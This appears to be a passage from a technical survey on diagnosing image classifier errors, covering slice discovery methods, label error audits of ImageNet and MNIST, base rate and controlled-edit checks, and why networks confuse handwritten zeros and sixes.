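All these methods require a person to look through the images and notice a pattern, as Anirudh and colleagues did with hidden faces. Slice discovery tries to automate that step. A slice is a group of images that share a trait. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error slice as one where the classifier's error rate is much higher than on images of the same class without the trait. If a network misclassified 20 of 50 tabbies with hidden faces and 19 of the other 950 tabbies, the error rates would be 40% and 2%, and the tabbies with hidden faces would form an error slice.

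Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model that has learned from pairs of images and text, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers. It can do the same for a phrase, so images and phrases are directly comparable.
2. **Slice.** A clustering method groups images that have similar numbers and also similar labels and predictions. A cluster might hold tabbies that the classifier calls Great Danes.
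3. **Describe.** Domino looks for phrases whose numbers match those of the cluster, ideally something like "a cat seen from behind".

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class, much like cats seen from behind. In others they added wrong labels to one subclass, or made the class correlate with something irrelevant. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. Because it missed nearly two thirds of the known slices, failing to find a weakness with Domino is only weak evidence that a classifier has none.

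Later methods do better on the same kind of test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 cases from a public version of the benchmark, each with a ResNet-18, and its method beat Domino on precision for all three types of slice. Precision here means the share of the top 10 or 25 images in a discovered slice that belong to the known one. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that evaluations mostly use this measure because recall, the share of the known slice that a method recovers, depends heavily on how one matches discovered slices to known ones. A method with high precision can give a person ten good examples of a failure but may still miss the rest of the slice, so precision doesn't help estimate how common the failure is.

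In *CB-SLICE*, the most recent evaluation, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that Domino's descriptions come from a separate model and may have little to do with why the classifier failed. For example, CLIP may describe a group as "cats on sofas" when the classifier failed because the sofa arm hid the cats' faces. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict traits that people can name and then predict the class from those traits alone. For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE sets one trait at a time to "absent" and "present" and measures how much the class probabilities change. It then groups the errors by their most influential traits and names the traits that define each group. Konforti and colleagues report that it recovers known biases better than earlier methods across several benchmarks.

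Changing a trait inside the model gives better evidence about the cause of an error than a caption from another model does. But the method needs this kind of classifier and a label for every trait in the training images. If nobody recorded whether the face was visible, CB-SLICE can't identify hidden faces as the cause. The step from traits to class can also fail, so Konforti and colleagues' claim that systematic errors must come from wrongly predicted traits is too strong. CB-SLICE also groups only the errors, so it can find that many misclassified cats have hidden faces without checking how many correctly classified cats do too.

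### Choosing a method

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which test images does this classifier get wrong? | List of errors |
| Which new, unlabelled images should a person check first? | List of low-confidence answers, plus a random sample to catch confident errors |
| Which images have features that put them among the other class? | MARGIN |
| Is a misread image close to two classes or far from all of them? | Class map |
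| What might the classifier misread that the test set lacks? | Bayes-TrEx, for simple images such as digits |
| Do other models share the failures of ResNet-50? | ImageNet-A |
| How do models handle odd images that no model helped to choose? | D2O |
| Which trait goes with a higher error rate? | Slice discovery, followed by a count of the trait among correct answers |

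## Checking labels, ambiguity and base rates

A gallery of odd pictures from any of these methods supports a claim like "hidden faces cause this network to make mistakes" only if four conditions hold. The recorded labels must be right, people must agree on what the pictures show, and hidden faces must be more common among the failures than among other pictures. Hiding a face must also change the network's predicted label when nothing else changes.

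### Is the label right?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet. They first used a classifier and a method called confident learning to find suspicious labels. For each class, the method averages the probability that the classifier gives that class on images labelled with it. If the average for Great Dane is 0.8, a picture labelled Tabby Cat that gets 0.9 for Great Dane counts as a probable Great Dane. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many images, starting with those whose labelled class gets far less probability than some other class.

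Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then independently reviewed each flagged image. They saw clear examples of the recorded class and of the class the classifier predicted, and said whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded class alone, so an image that showed both classes could also count as an error.

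| | MNIST test set | ImageNet validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 100 | 5,440 |
| Errors according to the workers | 15 (0.15%) | 2,916 (5.83%) |
| Majority chose the other class | 10 | 1,428 |
| Majority chose both | – | 597 |
| Majority chose neither | 3 | 293 |
| No majority | 2 | 598 |

An MNIST label records which digit the form asked the writer to copy. It is wrong if the writer copied the wrong digit or wrote one that looks like another. Workers checked the 100 digits, out of 10,000, that a classifier had flagged, and found 15 wrong labels. There may be more among the 9,900 they didn't check. The best classifier's output differs from only 13 of the 10,000 labels, so wrong labels could account for many of those differences.

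The 5.83% estimate of ImageNet's label error rate is clearly too low. Experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with about five for the workers. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the others. Northcutt and colleagues weighted these rates by group size, with 89% of the dataset unflagged, and put the true rate nearer 20%. But more than half of the errors in the unflagged group were images that showed both the recorded class and another one, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong. Excluding such images from both groups lowers the estimate to about 9%.

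That is fairly close to the newest relabelling, ReImageNet, which *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* presented in August 2026. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation images and drew boxes around the objects that a person would notice within about five seconds. They could see a model's top 20 guesses and looked up difficult species online. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the images contained nothing from any ImageNet class. These figures could change slightly, because the annotators were not wildlife experts, the model's guesses may have influenced them, and a second round of checks was still under way.

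A third of the images (33.3%) showed objects from several classes. This share depends heavily on the labelling instructions. It was 14.9% in ReaL, an earlier set of revised labels, while *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 classes, reports roughly 40%. ImageNetV2 probably has a larger share of such images than the original ImageNet. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, against 16% for ImageNet by a comparable count. DINOv3's answers are marked wrong on one in four ImageNetV2 photographs, and some of those answers are therefore probably right.

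Wrong labels are much more common among the images that classifiers get wrong than in the whole dataset. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and checked the results against ReImageNet. By his count, 11.1% of all labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. About a fifth of all wrongly labelled images were misclassified by every classifier, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

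Only 11% of those 1,892 images were suitable as hard examples, with a correct label, a single labelled object, and no classifier naming anything that was actually there. Correctly labelled images can still be hard. Guo also took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that, according to both ReImageNet and ReaL, showed only the labelled class. A separate group of 36 models got 44% of these right, compared with 22% of the full 5,735.

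ImageNet-A's labels are more reliable. One annotator who labelled a sample without seeing any model's answers found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. When Guo ran a similar filter on ImageNet's own images without selecting any by hand, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong, so the hand selection by Hendrycks and colleagues probably removed many errors. But the sample is small, and the annotator found 60 of its 200 images unclear.

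Like MARGIN, confident learning flags atypical inputs along with wrong labels, so a person still has to check the flagged images. It flagged a correctly labelled airplane photographed from inside the cockpit and a sewing machine that was only partly in the picture. Marks and colleagues use one score to measure both how hard an image is and how likely its label is to be wrong. Checking a gallery of 20 animals or digits by eye takes a few minutes.

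### Do people agree?

A wrong answer on an ambiguous picture says little about the network. The way to find out whether a picture is ambiguous is to show it to several people separately, without the recorded label or the network's answer. Suppose a network answers "Great Dane" and ten people look at the same picture:

| Answers of ten people | Recorded label | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cat | Tabby Cat | The network failed |
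| 10 dog | Tabby Cat | The label is wrong |
| 5 cat, 5 dog | Tabby Cat | The picture is ambiguous |
| 10 cat | Great Dane | The label and the network are both wrong, but the test counts a correct answer |

Five people are enough to identify most very ambiguous pictures. If each person is equally likely to say cat or dog, all five will agree only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Milder doubt is harder to detect. If 80% of people would call a picture a cat, all five will do so about a third of the time. Guo also used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for each of 10,000 small photographs. With 50 votes, an estimated share of 80% is accurate to within about 11 percentage points.

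People often disagree about the labels in ImageNet as a whole. ReaL's annotators left about 6% of the images unlabelled as ambiguous, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, cite a 2020 study by Tsipras and colleagues in which, for 40% of the images, people chose another label as often as ImageNet's own. ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Much of this disagreement is about which of several objects to name, or about classes that are nearly the same. People who only have to choose between a tabby and a Great Dane should agree far more often.

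Agreement among workers does not guarantee a right answer either. Northcutt and colleagues show a camel spider that is mislabeled "tick" in ImageNet and that the workers mistook for a scorpion. Labeling cats, dogs and digits doesn't take the expertise needed to identify a camel spider.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful review of a leading model's errors. The model was a vision transformer with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. It made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 ImageNet images for which earlier researchers had listed the acceptable answers. Five reviewers voted separately on the 221 answers that nobody had assessed before, discussed their disagreements, and then reviewed the rest of the 676.

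The panel rejected 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) because the model's answer was correct or unclear, or because the original label was faulty. The other 378 were real mistakes. The reviewers rated 40.7% of those as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. These major mistakes came to about 154 images, or 23% of the apparent mistakes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes an older review of 400 errors that also found a substantial share of labels that were wrong or did not describe the main object.

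Discussion sometimes changed the result because one reviewer had noticed something the others had missed. In one case, the panel accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis look like in that city. Discussion is a good way to settle on the correct label, but most people would have been unsure about that car, so the votes from before the discussion measure ambiguity better.

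Most of the real mistakes were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. The reviewers judged only 7.9%, about 30 images, to be unusual examples of their class, the category closest to atypical inputs. The true share could be higher because the reviewers put each mistake in only one category. A dog seen from behind and mistaken for a similar breed would probably have counted as a confusion between breeds.

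Reviewing only the mistakes also makes a model look better than it is, because some of its successes match a wrong label. Guo measured this on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. On the half that comes from ImageNet, the best of his 103 models scored 62.5%. About half of its errors were on images whose accepted answers were all wrong. Adding ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers raised the score to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only classes that were in the picture, and left out images with no ImageNet class, the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and 13% of the model's earlier successes no longer counted as correct.

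Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet images whose labels workers had corrected. NASNet-large came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. Strong networks evidently learn some of a dataset's systematic labelling errors, so a gallery that contains only images where the prediction and label differ will miss some failures where the prediction matches a wrong label.

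### Is the trait more common among the failures?

Suppose a dataset has 2,600 pictures of tabbies and Great Danes, and a method flags 20 of them as confusing. The animal's face is hidden in 14 of the 20. Whether 14 is a lot depends on the base rate, the share of all 2,600 pictures with a hidden face.

| Base rate of hidden faces | Confusing, face hidden | Confusing, face visible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
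| 10% | 14 of 260 (5.4%) | 6 of 2,340 (0.26%) | 21 |
| 60% | 14 of 1,560 (0.90%) | 6 of 1,040 (0.58%) | 1.6 |
| 80% | 14 of 2,080 (0.67%) | 6 of 520 (1.15%) | 0.6 |

The gallery looks the same in all three cases. If hidden faces make up 10% of all pictures, a picture with a hidden face is 21 times as likely to be confusing as one with a visible face. At 60%, the difference is small and could easily be due to chance, since 20 pictures drawn at random would include 14 or more hidden faces about a quarter of the time. At 80%, pictures with hidden faces are less likely to be confusing than those with visible faces.

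A random sample of 200 of the 2,600 pictures is enough to estimate the base rate to within about 4 percentage points if the true rate is 10%, or about 7 if it is 60%. The person counting needs a fixed rule, such as "neither eye is visible", and should not know which pictures are the confusing ones. Otherwise they are likely to count a half-turned head as hidden in a confusing picture and as visible in any other. *MARGIN* gives no such count for its gallery of cats and dogs.

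### ImageNet-X

Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, did this kind of count for all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and a sample of 12,000 training images. A trained annotator compared each image with three typical pictures of its class and ticked the ways in which it differed. The typical pictures were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. There were 16 factors:

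- **Position and visibility:** pose, partial view, blocked by an object, blocked by a person, multiple objects, smaller, larger
- **Light and setting:** brighter, darker, background
- **Appearance:** colour, shape, texture, pattern, style, subcategory (such as a different breed)

Three of these are forms of occlusion. "Partial view" means that the edge of the picture cuts off part of the object, and the two "blocked" factors mean that something is in front of it. "Pose" is very broad, since annotators also ticked it when the object was in a different part of the frame. A cat seen from behind and a cat sitting further to the left would both count as "pose". No factor records whether a face is visible.

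Idrissi and colleagues then calculated an error ratio for each factor and model:

error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (error rate on all images)

Dividing the factor's share among the errors by its share among all images gives the same number. In the invented example with a base rate of 10%, the ratio would be 70% / 10% = 7 if all the confusing images were errors. This is lower than the 21 in the table because the comparison is with all images, including those with hidden faces. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference.

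The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate. Annotators ticked "pose" for 39,862 images, or 80%, so the ratio for pose could not go above 1.25 even if every error involved an unusual pose. For the main analysis, Idrissi and colleagues kept only one factor per image, the one closest to the annotator's written description of the difference. That left 15,031 images for pose and raised the maximum ratio to 3.3.

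| Factor | Images with the factor ticked | Images where it was the main factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 | ViT robust, including on dogs |
| Partial view | 1,504 | 640 | ViT robust overall, but not on snakes |
| Blocked by an object | 219 | 80 | ViT about 2.0 to 2.1 for occlusion |
| Blocked by a person | 105 | 60 | Best models have largely closed the gap |
| Texture | 878 | 283 | ViT about 2.1, ResNet-50 about 2.5 |

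ViT here is a vision transformer with 84% accuracy. "Robust" means that the factor was less common among the errors than among all images, so the ratio of the two frequencies was below 1. For snakes, however, partial views had a ratio of about 1.8 with ViT and 2.8 with DINO, a transformer that learned its features without labels.

Idrissi and colleagues compared 209 models in detail and found much the same pattern across them. Most did worse than their own average on texture, subcategory, shape, multiple objects and objects blocked by other objects, and relatively well on pose and partial view. Training on more data improved accuracy on all factors, but methods meant to make models more robust did not help much.

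The result shows that ordinary variation in pose does little harm, but it doesn't rule out that rare poses, such as animals facing away, are hard for a classifier. The pose category is so broad that a serious problem with a few hundred views from behind could go unnoticed among thousands of slightly different positions.

The ratio of 2 for occlusion is less certain than it looks. If it rests on the 80 images whose main factor was a blocking object, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.7 because of sampling error alone. Idrissi and colleagues also compared the original labels with ReaL and found that they were least accurate on the same factors that gave the models trouble. When something blocks the labeled object, it is nearly always a second object, which may belong to another ImageNet class. Some of the "errors" behind the ratio are therefore probably correct names for the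 object in front.

### Does changing only that trait change the answer?

Even a ratio of 21 would not prove that hidden faces cause the errors. Cats with hidden faces may also be smaller in the frame, curled up or half behind furniture. A controlled edit changes only one trait in a picture, so if the classifier's answer changes, the edit must have caused it.

To test the effect of hiding faces, one could take 100 cat pictures that the network classifies correctly, cover each cat's face with a patch and run the network again. As a control, one could repeat the test with an equally large patch on the cat's flank instead. If covering the face changes 30 answers and covering the flank changes 12, a patch anywhere on the cat would account for 12 of the 30 changes, and only the other 18 are evidence about faces.

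The scores are worth recording as well as the answers, because a count of changed answers misses pictures that move toward the decision surface without crossing it. Suppose a cat picture's score for Tabby Cat is 3.0 above its score for Great Dane, and covering the face cuts the lead to 0.5. With only these two classes, the network still answers Tabby Cat, but its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.62 and the picture has moved most of the way to the decision surface.

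The opposite edit, revealing the face in a picture that the network got wrong, would be at least as informative, but it is harder because the photograph didn't capture the face. A second photograph of the same animal in the same place is a close substitute. An image generator can add a face but may also change the fur or the lighting. Rendered 3D models allow exact control of the pose but look less like photographs.

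Covering a cat's face with a grey rectangle differs from photographing a cat whose face is hidden. The rectangle is itself an unusual object, probably rare in the training images, and it leaves the chest and front paws visible. A cat that has turned away shows its back and tail instead, and its outline is different. If a sofa arm hides the face, the image also contains evidence of a sofa. If the rectangle changes the network's output, this shows that the network uses the face, but not that missing faces explain its errors on natural photographs. If the rectangle has no effect, the turned body may still cause those errors.

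Cropping changes even more, because it removes the background and enlarges what is left. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* tested models on tight crops around the largest annotated object in each picture. Although the crops were meant to keep the whole object, accuracy fell from 87.75% to 78.46% for DINOv3 and from 91.43% to 80.64% for EVA-02, another strong vision transformer. EVA-02 lost 33.5 points on crops of every annotated object, but many of those were small background objects. In Borji's test on the cluttered photographs of ImageNet-A, cropping raised accuracy. So if cropping off a cat's head changes the answer, the missing head may not be the reason. A fair control would be to crop the same amount from the other side of the picture.

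Trying many edits until one works is also misleading. Guo looked at correctly labelled images that ResNet-50 misclassified in the standard central crop. For 90% of them, at least one of the 324 zoomed crops produced the recorded label, but the same was true of 78% of the images whose recorded label was wrong. With enough crops, the network will often give the label someone is looking for, even if that label is wrong, so it is safer to choose one edit and one control before running the network.

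## Handwritten zeros and sixes

Handwritten digits are easier to experiment on than photographs of cats because they have no background, and a researcher can lengthen the tail of a stroke or cut a gap in a loop without changing anything else. Researchers can therefore work out fairly exactly why a particular 0 resembles a 6, although networks confuse the two quite rarely.

### What separates a 0 from a 6

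People often write a 0 or a 6 in a single anticlockwise stroke that starts at the top. The pen returns to its starting point for a 0, but for a 6 it turns in early and meets its own line partway up the left-hand side. Both digits have one hole, so counting holes can distinguish a 6 from a 5 (none) or an 8 (two) but not from a 0.

Handwritten 0s and 6s differ in the size and position of the loop and in the tail above it. A rough measure is the height of the loop divided by the height of the whole digit, which is 1 for a clean 0 and perhaps 0.6 for an ordinary 6. People can also write digits with ratios from 0.7 to 0.9, and somewhere in that range readers will start to disagree about whether the digit is a 0 or a 6.

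LeCun's group scaled the MNIST digits in a way that makes short tails harder to see. Suppose someone writes a 6 with a loop 8 mm high and a tail that rises another 2 mm. When the whole digit is scaled to 20 pixels high, the loop takes up 16 pixels of that height and the tail 4. If the stroke is 3 pixels wide, the tail covers about 12 pixels, or 1.5% of the 784 in the image. Without the tail, the scaling would stretch the loop to the full 20 pixels and the 6 would become a 0.

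Turning an ordinary 0 into a 6 changes perhaps 60 pixels, less than 8% of the image. If the 0 is 16 pixels wide and has a 3-pixel stroke, its hole is 10 pixels across. Adding a bar across the hole changes about 30 pixels, and opening a gap in the upper right side changes perhaps another 30. With the bar but without the gap, the digit has two holes and looks like an 8, so a 0 that changes gradually into a 6 may look like an 8 along the way.

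### Borderline forms

*Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides tools to measure and alter MNIST digits. The tools enlarge each digit, reduce it to a skeleton (a thin line along the middle of the stroke), and find the skeleton's tips, where the line ends, and its forks, where it branches. The skeleton of a clean 0 is a ring with no tips or forks, while that of a 6 is a ring with a tail, so it has one of each. Counting tips and forks is therefore a good way to tell the two digits apart, but only when they are written neatly.

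| Form | What happens to the shape | Why it is confusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 whose closing stroke overshoots | A tail appears at the top | The skeleton has one fork and one tip, like a 6 |
| 6 with a short tail | The loop takes up most of the height | Only a few pixels of tail remain |
| 6 with a loop that fills the height | The tail runs beside the loop and not above it | The loop is as tall as that of a 0 |
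| Strongly slanted 0 | The top moves sideways | The upper end is where the tail of a 6 would be |
| 0 or 6 with a broken loop | The hole opens | Neither digit has its hole any more |

A reader can tell an overshooting 0 from a 6 only by its proportions. The tail of the 0 is usually short and leaves the ring near the top, while the tail of a 6 leaves lower down and continues upwards. When the ring is small and the overshoot is long, this difference disappears.

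Slant alone probably does less harm. Castro and colleagues measure it as the shear angle needed to make the digit upright. A 30° slant shifts the top of a 20-pixel digit about 12 pixels to one side. That changes a lot of pixels, but MNIST has plenty of slanted digits for a network to train on, and many text-recognition systems straighten the characters first. A slanted 0 that also overshoots is a harder case.

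The two zeros that scored high for 6 on Raymaekers and colleagues' class map had broken loops. If the loose end of such a 0 curls inside the ring, the stroke becomes a spiral, and a quickly written 6 can look the same.

### How often networks confuse them

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true digit and a column for each predicted digit. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) includes one for a small convolutional network that classified 98.46% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The network made 154 errors and misread 0 less often than any other digit. An even split would be about 15 errors per digit, so it misread at most 15 of the 980 zeros.

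According to Sikar and colleagues' description of the matrix, the network never took a 0 for a 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and apparently never for an 8 or 9 either. That leaves 6 and 7, and since a 7 looks nothing like a 0, the network probably took most of the misclassified zeros for sixes. So 6 may well be its most common wrong answer for a 0, but only a handful of images are involved.

The likely alternatives to a 6 seem to be more varied. Sikar and colleagues show two sixes from the training set that the network classified correctly, but with 5 as a strong second candidate for one and 8 for the other. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) show test images labelled 6 that their network classified as 4 and 5.

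Classifiers confuse other pairs of digits more often than 0 and 6. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2012) averaged the outputs of 35 networks, most of which received digits squeezed or stretched to one of six widths. On 58,000 NIST digits, this system made about 450 errors, most often confusing 4 and 9. Fang and Lin (*Multi-Subspace Neural Network for Image Recognition*, 2020) found three difficult pairs in MNIST.

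| Study | Digits | Error rate | Most common confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2012 | NIST | 0.77% | 4 and 9 |
| Fang and Lin, 2020 | MNIST | 0.95% | 2 and 7, 3 and 5, 4 and 9 |
| Sikar and colleagues, 2024 | MNIST | 1.54% | 9 read as 7 |

Fang and Lin trace their network's confusion of 2 and 7 to single strokes. The sevens that it classified as 2 all had a horizontal line through the stem, which it may have treated as the base of a 2. In most of the twos that it classified as 7, the writer had drawn the curved top almost as a straight line. A single stroke, the tail, also distinguishes a 6 from a 0. But a crossed 7 is a standard way of writing the digit, while a 6 with almost no tail is usually careless. That could be why the network confuses 2 and 7 more often than 0 and 6.

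These results don't fit well with the list of hard pairs from Amarnath and Vinay Kumar, which includes 6 and 0. The pair in *MARGIN* is better taken as an illustration than as a hard case. If a fairly ordinary network gets at least 965 of 980 zeros right, it must classify many of the strange-looking ones correctly, and it may do so for the digits that Anirudh and colleagues printed.

The ranking of pairs can change with image quality. Sikar and colleagues also applied 12 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, to the test digits at ten strengths. Average accuracy fell from 97.61% at the weakest level to 48.83% at the strongest. By their measure of how likely each confusion was, 9 read as 7 no longer stood out, though 7 read as 2 still did. However, one very odd 9 could change the result, because the measure depends on the single image of each digit whose output came closest to the typical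 output for the other digit.

Cireşan and colleagues' system made only 23 errors on the MNIST test set. Many of those digits had broken or strange strokes, or wrong labels, and for 20 of the 23 the correct digit was the system's second choice. When the researchers trained it on letters as well as digits, it had trouble telling 0 from the letter O, which in ordinary handwriting looks more like a 0 than any 6 does.

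### Digits that may have the wrong label

Geng and colleagues wanted a way to certify a network's answers. For each digit, they recorded which of the network's internal neurons were active and which were inactive on the training images. The pattern for 6 consists of the neurons that were in the same state, active or inactive, for every training 6. A test image matches the pattern if it puts all those neurons in the same states. A stricter version also includes neurons that were in the same state for at least 99% of the training sixes, so an image has to match on more neurons.

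| Pattern | Test images of that digit that match | Other test images that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0, neurons consistent on all training zeros | 967 of 980 | 20 |
| 0, neurons consistent on at least 99% | 775 of 980 | 1 |
| 6, neurons consistent on all training sixes | 937 of 958 | 26 |
| 6, neurons consistent on at least 99% | 726 of 958 | 4 |

The "other" images can be any digit, so their number doesn't show how many zeros were mistaken for sixes. Geng and colleagues print some that the network also misclassified, including three labeled 0, 3 and 5 that it classified as 6, and others that it classified as 0. They argue that a person would say the labels on these images are wrong, not the network.

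Geng and colleagues may be right that some of these digits are mislabeled. A 5 whose lower curve closes has the hole and tail of a 6. Northcutt and colleagues' reviewers also found wrong labels in the MNIST test set, so a few such digits should exist. But the matching pattern isn't evidence of a wrong label, because it comes from the same network as the answer. An image that this network processes like a 6 will tend to match its pattern for 6 whether the label is right or wrong. The argument rests on how the digits look to Geng and colleagues, who knew both the label and the network's answer. They also chose the examples because they found them interesting, so the examples can't show what share of the network's errors are label errors.

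### Changing the handwriting on purpose

Morpho-MNIST allows a cleaner test because it alters one property of a digit at a time. Castro and colleagues can thin the strokes by about 70%, double their thickness, swell one spot, or add fractures (small breaks across the stroke). They measure slant, length, width and height but do not alter them. Researchers still use these measurements. For example, *LeapFactual* (2025) compares the thickness, length and slant of digits and reports each difference as a share of the true value.

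A fractured digit has three breaks, each 1.5 pixels wide. Castro and colleagues used three because a single break is easy to mistake for a natural gap between strokes. They also kept the breaks at least 2 pixels away from tips and forks. A clean 0 has no tips or forks, so a break can fall anywhere on the ring and open it. On a 6, a break can open the loop or cut the tail but can't fall where the two meet. Fractures are therefore a reasonable test of how a classifier handles broken loops, but they don't test how it handles a break at the join that distinguishes a 6 from a 0.

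Castro and colleagues trained four simple classifiers on ordinary MNIST digits, then tested them on a mixture of ordinary, swollen and fractured ones. A third of the test digits were ordinary, so the right-hand column below excludes that third.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Swollen or fractured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 96.25% | 94.7% |
| Support vector machine | 95.71% | 90.9% |
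| Fully connected network | 97.97% | 90.7% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 98.95% | 93.5% |

The convolutional network goes from about one error in 95 digits to one in 15, which makes it less accurate than nearest neighbours, a method that compares each image with the most similar training images. Castro and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours does well because swelling and fractures affect only a few pixels, which hardly changes the distance between two images. They also say that people can still identify the altered digits easily. If so, most of the new errors are on digits that are atypical but not ambiguous. The accuracies cover all ten digits together, so accuracy on zeros and sixes could be higher or lower than average.

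Stroke thickness matters for these two digits because a thick pen can fill in a small loop. A 6 with a loop 12 pixels high has a hole 6 pixels high if the stroke is 3 pixels thick, and no hole if it is 6 pixels thick. A 0 that is 20 pixels high still has a hole 8 pixels high with the thicker stroke.

In another experiment, Castro and colleagues trained LeNet-5 only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels. To measure its uncertainty about thicker ones, they switched off random parts of the network several times and checked how much its answers varied. Uncertainty was clearly higher for strokes above about 5 pixels, but it did not jump at 3 pixels, where the unfamiliar digits began. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar digit, the network would be more uncertain about the unfamiliar one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone using this measure to find sixes with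 filled-in loops would therefore miss many of them.

### Digits between two classes

Researchers can study borderline digits more directly by generating them and asking people what they see. Vlaar (2021) used GAN-generated images that show the transition from one MNIST digit to another in *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*. Human volunteers and several neural networks classified the images.

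Networks with the same accuracy on the ordinary test set behaved differently on these images. This can happen because nearly all the test digits are clear, and two networks can agree on the clear ones while placing the decision boundary between 0 and 6 in different positions. Two networks that both score 99% could therefore disagree about whether an overshooting 0 is a 0 or a 6.

Vlaar also found that more accurate networks misclassified fewer of the generated images, and that their answers on images people found difficult varied less from one training run to the next. This consistency can mislead someone who retrains a network to check a doubtful answer. If half the volunteers see a 0 and half a 6, the digit is still ambiguous even when ten training runs all answer 6. Vlaar leaves open how a network should treat such images. A confidence near 0.5 would at least show the user that the digit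 could be either.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, measured how much people's answers vary on digits of this kind. They worked in three steps:

1. **Generate.** A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, drew the digits. At each step, Wei and colleagues nudged the image either towards a tie between two digits for one classifier, or towards a confident disagreement between two classifiers.
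2. **Filter.** They asked people whether earlier generated images were digits at all, trained a model on the answers of 276 of them, and used it to discard images that looked too little like digits.
3. **Ask.** They had 400 people name the digit in 500 images each. They excluded 154 people who did badly on check questions, which left 246 people and 116,715 answers for 19,943 images.

For a tie between 0 and 6, the quantity to minimise is

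L = −½ ln p₀ − ½ ln p₆

where p₀ and p₆ are the classifier's probabilities for the two digits. At 0.5 each, L is 0.69, its lowest possible value. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 1.20, so the nudges push the image back towards the decision surface.

Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits and each of those digits got at least 10%. This standard is easy to meet because each image got only about six answers on average. If the intended digits are 1 and 7, five answers of 1 and one of 7 are enough, even if the person who answered 7 pressed the wrong key.

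By this measure, people split most often between 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, with success rates above 35% for each pair. The rates for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8 were below 3%. Wei and colleagues don't mention 0 or 6 in either group. Over all the images, people answered 0, 6 and 9 more often than other digits, about 15% of the time each, compared with about 6% for each digit from 1 to 5. The filter may have kept more images with loops, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people tend to see loops in odd shapes.

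For about half of the images, people agreed almost completely. An image that a network scores as a tie between two digits is therefore often easy for people to read, as Booth and colleagues also found with the samples from Bayes-TrEx. For one of the five classifiers, a small convolutional network called VGG, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order. The correlation may be low partly because Wei and colleagues chose the images by the classifiers' own probabilities. After they trained VGG further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74, so a network can learn which digits people find ambiguous from examples of their disagreements.

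The experiment also supports Vlaar's point about test accuracy. VGG classified 98.2% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly, and a network without convolutional layers classified 98.3% correctly. When the two gave different answers for an image, people chose VGG's answer nearly 60% of the time and the other network's only about 30% of the time. So although their test accuracy was almost the same, VGG's decision surface seems to be much closer to where people would put it.

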